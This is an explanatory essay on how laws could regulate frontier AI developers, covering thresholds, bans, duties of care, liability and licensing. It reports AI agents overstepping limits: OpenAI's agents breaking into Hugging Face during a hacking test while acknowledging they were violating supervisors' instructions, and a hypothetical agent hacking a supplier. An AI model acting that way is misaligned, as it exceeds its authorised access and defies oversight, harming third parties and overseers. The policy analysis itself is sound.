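Caputo (2025) explains that while pretraining drove progress, regulators could track the chips, see which companies were scaling up, and roughly predict what the next model would be able to do. Rules that depend on those signals lose much of their value if progress comes from something other than pretraining.

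### Waiting for a dangerous capability

A law could apply directly to any model with a dangerous capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen, instead of relying on proxies. It would cover a cheap distilled model as readily as an expensive one.

The main weakness of using capability tests to decide which models are covered is that the results may not arrive in time. Dangerous abilities emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. By the time someone confirms that a model can plan a serious cyberattack, the weights exist, employees may be using them, and a thief may have copied them. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test meant to measure how well OpenAI's models could hack. Duties triggered by the results would have come too late to require secure containment during that test.

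A second problem, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that a developer could stay outside the law by not looking for dangerous abilities. The public still depends heavily on developers to find them, so this kind of trigger could reduce the information regulators most need. Experts also disagree about which test results should cause alarm, so a legislature that wrote today's tests into a statute would settle that question before researchers had.

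These objections are strongest when capability is the only trigger. The EU avoids the worst of them by presuming that models trained with enough compute have high-impact capabilities, so a developer cannot escape coverage by declining to test. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations based on evidence such as its benchmark results and number of users. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, a proposed California ballot measure would have a new state commission set a capability threshold, but would apply it only to companies that also passed a test of scale, such as their valuation or spending.

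### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage mainly on the company. In their sample clause, the law covers a developer if it spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They leave open what the law would require of these companies, which could range from publishing information to accepting supervision as close as a nuclear plant's.

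They favor duties on the whole company partly because some dangers don't come from a single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a new training method, or hire a saboteur who disables its safety systems. A rule about models above a certain size could miss both failures, because neither is a property of a model. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for instance if a capable agent can query a weaker model that contains non-public information about pathogens. A duty on the whole company can cover its security, its staff and all its models.

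Regulators can approve a drug as a product because a pill does not become riskier after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can quickly become dangerous if the bank is badly run, so American law regulates banks largely as institutions. Frontier AI seems closer to banking in this respect, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them after release.

Company-based rules also remove the need to decide what counts as a new model for disclosure. If a developer must publish a report for each new model, lawyers have to decide whether a fine-tuned version or an old model with new tools qualifies. A covered company could instead report at fixed intervals on any major new capability in anything it is training, storing or selling, with an extra report before an especially risky decision.

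The obvious way to evade a company threshold is to split the company. A developer could divide $1.8 billion of research spending between two subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already disregard such arrangements in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that so few companies work at the frontier that a sham split would be easy to notice. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act add affiliates' figures to the developer's own.

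The FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another entity "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent company that owns the developer directly. Suppose a parent with $20 billion in revenue directly owns an AI laboratory that earns almost nothing. The laboratory's lawyers could argue that the parent's revenue does not count and that the laboratory therefore belongs in neither tier. Courts might reject that reading, but adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would rule it out.

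Research done under contract is harder for a law to cover than research done by a subsidiary. Lifland and colleagues worry that developers under SB 27 could leave research to start-ups, which would use the developers' models without facing the same limits and then pass the results back. An independent start-up is not an affiliate. The bill also counts only spending on models above 10²⁵ operations, so a company might escape the bill's $1 billion test by moving research to models below that threshold.

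A more basic objection is that a company threshold misses dangerous models from small companies. In the findings of SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules might not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and admit that they have no very good answer. They maintain that the biggest developers would still need special rules, because new dangers are likely to appear there first. That is a good reason to regulate the biggest developers, but it does not justify ignoring a small developer whose model can already help make a weapon.

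### Keeping thresholds up to date

A compute threshold written into a statute will become outdated, and it can end up too low or too high. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations, so the law begins to cover models well behind the frontier unless the threshold is raised. Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let developers build dangerous models with fewer operations, and the law begins to miss these models unless the threshold is lowered.

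The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not reduce them. The official must review the thresholds at least every two years, publish the conclusion, and give at least 180 days' notice before a change takes effect. Under the same clause, the official must choose levels that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances will often be a reason to lower a threshold, which the official could not do.

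If training efficiency triples every year, a developer could match a model that takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today with about 4 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 1.3 × 10²⁵ after two. By the first review, new models as capable as today's frontier models could fall far below the federal threshold. The Under Secretary could record this, but only Congress could act on it.

There is a reasonable argument for letting an official raise a threshold but not lower it. Lowering a threshold brings new companies under the law and exposes them to penalties, and legislators may not want an unelected official to decide that, whereas raising it only removes burdens. Investors in a young company also gain some certainty, because the company can come under the law only if its own activities grow. The drawback is that the law can fall behind if models below the threshold turn out to be dangerous,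 and people may get hurt.

California's legislature kept the power to change which developers SB 53 covers. An earlier draft let the attorney general do this by regulation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the legislature removed that provision and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opposition. The state's Department of Technology must instead recommend changes to the definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The June federal discussion draft also called for annual recommendations, starting in 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. AB 1 shows that a legislature can propose a tenfold cut little more than a year after enacting a law, though passing the cut may take much longer.

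The EU gives its executive more discretion. The European Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. A similar power in the FRONTIER Act, with the same 180 days' notice and a chance for Congress to object, would address much of the concern about unelected officials.

Company thresholds probably need less frequent revision than model thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the identity and spending of the leading companies to change more slowly than their models, and generalist legislators can understand a budget more easily than a training method. Inflation and industry growth will still make a fixed $1 billion threshold cover more companies over time.

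### Combining the triggers

When a law combines several tests, its coverage depends greatly on whether the drafters join them with "and" or "or". SB 1047 required both 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in training costs, so that the bill would not cover cheap models as the price of computation fell. Joining tests with "and" protects small companies, but each added condition also gives other companies another way to avoid coverage.

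Suppose a developer has $200 million in annual revenue, spends $1.5 billion a year on research, and has a model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, the smaller model in the calculation above. If it sells the model in Europe, the EU's extra duties would presumptively apply. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would not cover it, because it has never trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would be a large developer under AB 1 and a very large developer under SB 27. Few people would call a company with that research budget a start-up, so the American compute threshold does the most harm here when a developer must meet it before anything else in the law applies.

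The law would close this gap if it covered any developer that crossed either a compute threshold or a high spending threshold. Basic duties, such as reporting incidents and protecting weights, would then apply to all of that developer's general-purpose models. Heavier duties could depend on spending alone, since they cost the most to meet. This approach would cover a company that distils its best model into a small one, runs thousands of copies of a model, or makes progress through reinforcement learning.

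A threshold based on compute and spending would not cover a small company with a cheap and dangerous model. A capability trigger is most useful there, because it would let the regulator cover a particular developer based on test results or an incident. Compute and spending would still determine the ordinary cases, so developers could no longer avoid most of the law by refusing to test. The regulator should impose only the duties that address the danger found. A 20-person company whose biology model gives weapons advice needs to secure the weights and restrict access before it needs the annual audit programme of a company with billions in revenue.

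## Restricting dangerous conduct

Once legislators have decided which companies and models a law covers, they must decide what those companies and their models' users may not do. A developer trains a model, a deployer builds it into a product or runs it in a business, and a user gives it instructions. One company can fill all three roles, as OpenAI did when it tested its own models' hacking skills and the models broke into Hugging Face.

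Older criminal laws already allow the punishment of a user who asks a model for help with a crime, but that user may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. In a statement that Senator Chuck Schumer's office published, Mackenzie Arnold says liability does too little to deter people who know they are breaking the law. Developers and some deployers have the most control over whether such people get hold of powerful systems. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several U.S. senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for makers as well as users of advanced models.

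Restrictions on conduct take four main forms.

| Form | What the accuser must prove | Who the accuser is | When the law acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Someone built, sold or used the forbidden thing | A regulator, or a prosecutor if the ban is criminal | Before any harm |
| Specific safeguard duty | A required precaution was missing or inadequate | Usually a regulator | Before any harm |
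| General duty of care | The developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have taken | Usually a regulator or attorney general | Before or after harm, depending on the statute |
| Liability for damage | The developer's conduct or model caused the damage and, in a negligence case, the developer was careless | The injured person or company | After harm |

Bans and specific safeguards require legislators to know in advance what is dangerous. Duties of care and liability rules leave more of that judgment to regulators and courts, who often make it only after something has gone wrong.

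### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

The EU banned nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, in the same 2026 amendment that postponed its rules for high-risk AI. EU officials signed the amendment on 8 July, as ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reports, and companies had until 2 December to comply. The ban covers images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without consent, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the vote. It also covers child sexual abuse material.

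According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the agreed ban stops companies from selling systems whose purpose is to create this material or that lack reasonable safety measures to prevent it. It also bars deployers from using any system to make it.

If an app's advertisements promise to undress anyone in a photo, a regulator needs little more evidence than the advertisements, and no victim has to come forward. A general-purpose image generator has no such purpose, so the regulator would have to test its safeguards, which makes that part of the ban a specific safeguard duty. Deciding which safeguards are "reasonable" is difficult. If users make a million attempts a month to create fake nudes and a filter stops 99% of them, 10,000 still get through. The company might answer that a stricter filter would also block harmless pictures of people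 in swimwear.

The AI Act also leaves a gap for individuals, because its general definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes. If a teenager makes a fake nude of a classmate at home, mainly national criminal law applies. The EU ban should still make the tool harder to find, since national authorities can remove unsafe products from the market (Euronews, 2026).

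This ban is workable because the forbidden output is itself the harm and almost nobody has a legitimate reason to produce it. Legislators could define that output without predicting how the technology would develop.

Laws can require safeguards against dangers that are harder to ban. A law could require a developer to encrypt its model weights or keep a working means of shutting a model down, and an inspector could check either one. But people learn to get around particular safeguards, and a company that installs the filter named in a statute has complied even if instructions for bypassing it are widely available online a month later. Drafters can reduce this problem by requiring a result, such as skilled testers failing to get weapons instructions out of the model, and letting the company choose the method.

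### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a far broader ban on 23 September 2026. Their bill, which has not become law, would permanently prohibit building or deploying artificial superintelligence. In *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, Stan (2026) describes this as a system that either outperforms people at most intellectual tasks or could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. The bill would also halt work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

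The sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), went further by covering systems that merely "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

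The most disputed part of the bill concerns systems that are not superintelligent. The bill lists six "precursor" characteristics, which it defines as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. A prosecutor would have to show that a system had such a capacity, but not that it had hurt anyone or would ever become superintelligent.

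Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that this would outlaw models already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, which stated that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and described models hacking into computers by circumventing restrictions, another listed trait. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice an earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could dispute whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier. The criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations, so a developer that knowingly ignored a serious risk could be guilty without intending to break the law.

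The word "possess" would extend the ban well beyond the companies that train models. If an open-weight model had one of the traits, a university laboratory with a copy could be violating the ban. A safety researcher might need that copy to find out how dangerous the model was.

The sponsors could reply that the breadth is necessary because people might no longer be able to enforce a law that applied only once a superintelligent system existed. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that Sanders told the Associated Press such a system "could act independently of human control". Some people in the industry agree, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI and supported the bill on the ground that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation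 to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* presents the bill as a way to stop companies from building machines that humans cannot control. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements to the same end.

Some people who favour strong regulation still oppose the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and thinks the country may need a pause, perhaps for years, but he objects to a permanent ban by one country acting alone.

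Acting before superintelligence exists makes sense, but the precursor test is a poor way to do it. A model that speeds up AI research may also speed up research on making AI safe, and the test forbids the ability itself, however it is used. Legislators could instead forbid an act, such as letting AI systems design and train their successors without human approval. Casar may be moving in that direction. In November he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that repeatedly builds better AI) and said it might attract Republican support. The September bill mentions the term once without defining it, so a narrower bill would need to define it.

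### The duty of care from SB 1047 to the Senate draft

A legislature that cannot list every dangerous act can require developers to take reasonable care. The law already holds drivers and doctors to that standard. For a frontier developer, reasonable care might mean testing a model for weapons knowledge before release, watching its agents during tests and delaying a launch if the results are bad.

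Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024 (Weil 2024, *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*). The version the legislature passed that August required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing unreasonable risks of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. It prohibited them from releasing a model that posed such a risk. It also required them to be able to shut down every copy of a model under their control. The state's attorney general would have enforced the bill, but because of late amendments, he could in most cases have sought fines only after a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

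Governor Gavin Newsom's veto message objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could therefore give the public a false sense of security. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward* reports that many people saw the veto as a way to protect OpenAI. Newsom's stated objection was more to the bill's coverage than to its standard of care, but the law he signed a year later also applied to large models and dropped the duty of care.

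New York's legislature passed a similar rule in June 2025. Its version of the RAISE Act prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the bill, and the final law does not include this prohibition.

New York's rule was worded as a ban but worked like a duty of care. A regulator can identify a nudification app by looking at it, but competent engineers can disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is unreasonable. A developer therefore could not be sure before a launch whether it was legal. The FRONTIER Act would leave developers with much the same uncertainty, because its test compares a model's benefits with its catastrophic risk.

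The idea returned in the U.S. Senate in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that negotiators were drafting a bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would apply only to the most advanced models, override state AI laws and let the government block some releases. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not published a text by mid-September.

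The reported wording leaves open whether a developer is responsible for the quality of its precautions. A developer could design a model "with the goal" of preventing a catastrophe and still do the work badly. A duty to take reasonable care would make the developer responsible for that failure.

Five days after the Reuters report, 20 organizations urged the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards instead of leaving the task to AI companies. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), does not criticize the duty of care by name, but it points to a danger in relying on it. A court that asks what a reasonable developer would do may look first at what other developers do, so loose supervision of tests can seem reasonable if every company practices it.

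Courts do not have to accept an industry's usual practice as careful enough. In the *T.J. Hooper*, an American case of 1932, two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm. Like many other tugs, they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. The court still held the owners responsible, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A judge could reason the same way about AI, but only after harm had occurred. Governments could set standards for developers to follow beforehand, while the general duty would cover dangers that the standards had missed.

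### Negligence and strict liability

Liability lets an injured person sue for compensation. American law already allows such suits against AI developers under ordinary negligence rules. The claimant must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused the damage, and that the law compensates that kind of damage.

A formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge helps explain carelessness. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is smaller than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss:

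> B < P × L

Suppose better monitoring would have cost a developer $2 million and eliminated a 1% chance of an attack costing $300 million. The expected loss was $3 million, so the developer should have paid for the monitoring. Courts rarely have such precise figures, and for a new model the probability may be little more than a guess.

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. American courts apply it to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, that remain dangerous even when people do them carefully. The claimant must still prove that the activity caused the damage. Weil argued in 2024 that developers of frontier models should be strictly liable for the harm those models cause, and thought SB 1047 did not do enough to protect the public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would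 apply strict liability to catastrophic harms from frontier models.

Supporters of strict liability argue that it gives developers better incentives. In a negligence case, a judge can ask only whether the developer failed to take a precaution that the claimant identified. A strictly liable developer pays either way, so it has reason to look for precautions that outsiders would never think of. The Future of Life Institute says this would encourage developers to make models safe before release. Critics worry that developers would keep useful models off the market, since they would pay for the accidents while other people enjoyed most of the benefits.

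Neither kind of liability works well for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss to society is $1 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $100 million. It would save money by refusing to spend $300 million on a measure that removed the risk. Compulsory insurance could help, but insurers also have limited funds. Liability can therefore supplement rules that apply before a disaster, but it cannot replace them.

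Lawmakers are moving in opposite directions on AI developers' liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect developers who publish a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms, unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. These developers would owe victims nothing for critical harms caused by mere carelessness. In *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Wu (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act in October to make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

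The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. The Act is a House discussion draft that its three sponsors released on 2 December. "No industry gets to police itself", said Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The liability rule would suit the aim of preventing the industry from policing itself, because people outside the company could enforce it.

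### A hospital attack and the Hugging Face break-in

In a hypothetical case, a criminal poses as a security tester and asks a commercial model to find a way into a hospital's network. The model finds one. The criminal locks the hospital's records and demands a ransom, and the hospital loses $30 million. It cannot find the criminal, so it sues the model's developer for negligence.

The hospital might be able to prove carelessness, for example if the developer's monitoring system flagged the account and nobody looked. Causation is harder to prove. The developer will argue that the criminal could have found the same flaw with a rival's model or an ordinary hacking tool, so its own carelessness made no difference. Even if the hospital disproves that, the developer can argue that the criminal's free choice, not the model, was the legal cause of the damage. Arnold warns that courts may treat an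 intentional bad act as an intervening cause that breaks the causal link between the developer's conduct and the victim's harm.

Another person's wrongdoing does not always break the chain of causation. A landlord who ignores a broken front door after a series of burglaries may have to compensate the next tenant who is burgled, because another burglary was easy to foresee. New York's June 2025 version of the RAISE Act used a similar idea. Harm by a human wrongdoer would have counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the wrongdoer's conduct was a foreseeable result of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it. The unread alert in the hospital case would help to prove all three.

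Under strict liability, the hospital would not have to prove that the developer ignored the alert. Strict liability would not resolve either dispute about causation, though, and the Future of Life Institute's bill might not apply because it covers only catastrophic harm. The SAFE AI Act's rule would probably not help either, because the criminal intended the attack and the model did what the criminal asked.

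The Hugging Face break-in raises different problems because OpenAI's agents attacked the company during a test, and no human criminal chose the target. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. They are still not legally responsible, because courts do not treat software as a person whose choice can relieve its maker of responsibility. The developer therefore cannot blame an intervening wrongdoer.

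Hugging Face could still have trouble with a negligence claim. It would have to show what a careful developer would have done differently, and most of the evidence is inside OpenAI. Its main loss also appears to be the cost of responding, and American courts often refuse compensation for carelessness that costs someone money without injuring a person or damaging property. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes a remedy for each problem. Courts would adopt a "malfunction doctrine", which would treat the model's misconduct as enough evidence of negligence for a jury to hear the case. They would also recognize a duty of care for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would.

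Under a strict liability rule, Hugging Face would need to prove only that OpenAI's models broke in and that the intrusion cost it money. The SAFE AI Act's rule fits these facts well, because OpenAI did not intend the attack and Hugging Face had no part in the test. The claim could still fail on causation, because a victim has to know whose model attacked it. Hugging Face stopped the agents days before OpenAI traced them to its own test. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might have had nobody to sue. A liability rule for autonomous agents therefore depends on duties to keep logs and report incidents.

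The case is harder when a customer is using the model. Suppose a retailer tells an AI agent to cut its delivery costs, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computer to change the prices. Neither the retailer nor the developer wanted that. The developer may blame the retailer for giving the agent too much freedom, and the retailer may blame the developer for selling an agent that breaks into computers. If the law made the developer pay the supplier first and let it then recover a share from a careless retailer, the supplier would not have to wait for the two companies to settle their dispute.

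### Developers who cannot control later users

Developers object that they should not be held responsible for what strangers do with their models. The objection is strongest for open-weight models, because their developers cannot block a user or recall a copy. If they had to pay for whatever users did later, they might stop publishing weights. University researchers, start-ups and companies that want to keep their data on their own machines would then lose models they can study and adapt.

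The usual reply is that the developer does control whether to publish the weights. It knows that people will remove the safeguards, so it can remove them first and test what the model does. If the model then gives a novice real help with a pathogen, the developer can keep the weights private. The Future of Life Institute's (2026) model bill on product liability builds on this reasoning. The developer would remain responsible as the manufacturer unless someone else altered the model both substantially and unforeseeably. Removing safeguards is a substantial change, but developers can foresee it, so they would remain responsible.

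Another reply is that several parties can share responsibility. Under the same bill, developers, distributors and deployers could all be liable, with each one's share depending on its contribution to the harm. The bill excludes anyone whose contribution was too remote for a reasonable jury to regard as a cause, as the Future of Life Institute sets out in its definition of the "value chain". SB 1047 would have drawn a firmer line, making anyone who spent more than $10 million and enough computing power on fine-tuning a covered model the responsible developer of the new version.

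These replies justify a duty to test before publishing better than they justify making developers pay for every later crime. Suppose a developer tests a stripped model thoroughly and finds that it gives no more help with weapons than models already available. Two years later, someone combines it with a tool that did not exist when it was tested and causes a disaster. Under negligence law, the developer's liability would depend on whether it could have foreseen this, so it would probably not be liable. Under strict liability it might have to pay, although it could have done nothing more except keep the model to itself. But some companies skip the tests or publish the weights despite alarming results, and because published weights cannot be recalled, there is reason to expect more care from them before release.

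## Licensing dangerous capabilities

Under duties of care and liability rules, a developer decides whether to release a model and answers for the decision later. A licensing requirement gives that decision to a public authority. The developer has to wait for approval even if its model is harmless, and the authority has to judge the model before it has hurt anyone.

### Developers, training runs and releases

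A government can license the company, much as it licenses a bank. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed this in September 2023 in their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. An independent body would license developers on condition that they test their models before deployment and report incidents. Such a licence covers more than any single model. But a careful company can still build a model that is too dangerous to release, so the authority usually needs to check the model too.

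A licence for a training run takes effect before there are weights to steal, unlike a check on a finished model. At that stage, the developer can show how it will guard the weights and contain the model during tests, but it cannot show what the model will be able to do. An authority that refused a licence would therefore be judging the model mainly by its size, which is a poor guide to danger.

Most current proposals concern the release of models. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill, which has not become law, would require developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing them.

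China has had something close to a release licence since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator. This is formally a filing, but officials can demand changes before they accept it, so in practice it works much like an approval. Officials are mainly concerned with what the service tells the public, especially about politics. The measures do not apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China, so a Chinese developer could run a hacking test like OpenAI's without filing anything under them.

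A licence for internal deployment would cover such a test. In their September letter to Senate leaders, the organizations that joined Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act, the House discussion draft, would have government evaluators test models at both points. It is hard to decide when internal deployment begins, because an engineer who runs a half-trained model for ten minutes to see whether it works is already using it. A law could instead require permission before a model first gets internet access, or before it works for hours unsupervised.

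### Exports and users

An export licence controls where a technology goes. In June, the United States closed two Anthropic models, apparently Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to non-US citizens. The Commerce Department restricted them because of their hacking abilities, according to Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. Congress wrote the export laws to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. They fit safety aims poorly because a restriction based on citizenship blocks a trusted British security engineer but not an American criminal.

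China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The commerce ministry gave preventing misuse as one aim, but the exemptions limit how much the controls can prevent, since a foreign criminal could still use a restricted model through its website.

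A user licence lets people with a good reason use dangerous capabilities. Anthropic already runs a private version of this. In November 2026 it released one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

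Tiered access lets approved users have a dangerous capability without giving it to everyone. A hospital's security team can ask Mythos to find flaws in the hospital's software while the public uses Fable to write letters. But this depends on Fable's safeguards, because a user who gets around them gets much of what Mythos offers without applying. A thief could also steal an approved organization's password, or one of its employees could mean harm.

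Anthropic decides for itself who qualifies for access. A state licence could give applicants published criteria and a right of appeal, and one approval could cover similar models from several companies. Officials would also hold a list of people with access to dangerous tools, and would have to keep that list secure. Licensing individual users makes most sense for a few capabilities, such as detailed help with dangerous pathogens. It is less suited to hacking, because millions of ordinary programmers need some knowledge of it.

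### From application to revocation

Suppose a developer has a model that can guide trained biologists through difficult laboratory work, and the law requires a licence before release. The developer first has to decide when to apply. If it submits an early version, later training may change what the model can do. If it waits for the finished model, the authority tests the version people will use, but by then the developer has set a launch date and its employees may have used the model for months.

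The application then needs evidence. The developer could supply its own tests, and the authority could ask for a trial comparing how well novices plan a dangerous experiment with and without the model. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would also have an outside evaluator examine the developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report. The evaluator could question the company and would publish a review of its conclusions. The evidence has to cover safeguards as well as abilities, because a model that contains the information needed to make a pathogen may be acceptable if skilled testers cannot extract it.

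The authority compares the evidence with a legal standard. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards, while the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. Anthropic's framework includes among its grounds for action a finding of significant risk of catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards. The authority would have to decide what counts as "significant" and explain its decision in guidance. In the biology case, it might refuse a licence if the model helped novices complete steps they could not complete with a search engine.

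The authority then makes a decision, usually by a deadline, and drafters need to specify what happens if it misses that deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticized a proposal under which CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. Developers could go ahead if CAISI did not finish in time. The institute concluded that the check would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. If a missed deadline counts as a refusal instead, the authority's delays hold up the developer.

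An authority that has doubts about a model can approve it with conditions instead of refusing it. It could require the developer of the biology model to limit detailed answers to verified laboratories, keep the weights in a secure facility, and apply again before connecting the model to automated laboratory equipment. The last condition matters because new tools can make an unchanged model more dangerous.

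The authority can revoke permission if the developer breaks a condition or new evidence appears. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the authority could first order the developer to disable biology answers and stop taking new customers. A complete shutdown would be riskier, since by then a hospital might depend on the model to schedule operations. In extreme cases, Anthropic's framework would let an agency require limits on the use of models already deployed. The decision to allow the release of an open-weight model is effectively final, because the developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

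### Approval before release and a power to block

An approval requirement and a power to block can both keep a dangerous model off the market, but they differ when the authority does nothing. If officials have time to examine only six of ten new models, the other four stay off the market under an approval requirement but go on sale under a power to block.

The two rules also differ when the evidence is uncertain. The first requires the developer to persuade the authority that its model is acceptable, while the second requires the authority to show that a model is unacceptable before blocking it. If neither can prove its case, the model stays in the laboratory under the first rule and reaches the public under the second.

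Schiff argued in September that Congress must not repeat its failure to regulate social media. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called putting truly independent monitors inside AI companies "one of the most promising suggestions". Under his MONITOR Act, independent verification organizations would assess models and the government would decide whether to approve them. The quality of a licence would therefore depend on private assessors as well as officials.

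Earlier Senate proposals mostly required less. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal returned in 2025 with a bill for compulsory testing by the Energy Department before models reach the market (discussed in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Within 360 days, Congress would receive a recommendation for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. MIRI, a research institute that warns about superintelligence, welcomes the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* as a way to prompt congressional action based on a better understanding of where the technology is heading. In September 2026, senators blocked a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board and provided for 45 days of access to models.

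Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act days after the June executive order, according to ArcaMax. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* explains that a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a product if a private verifier found it too dangerous to release.

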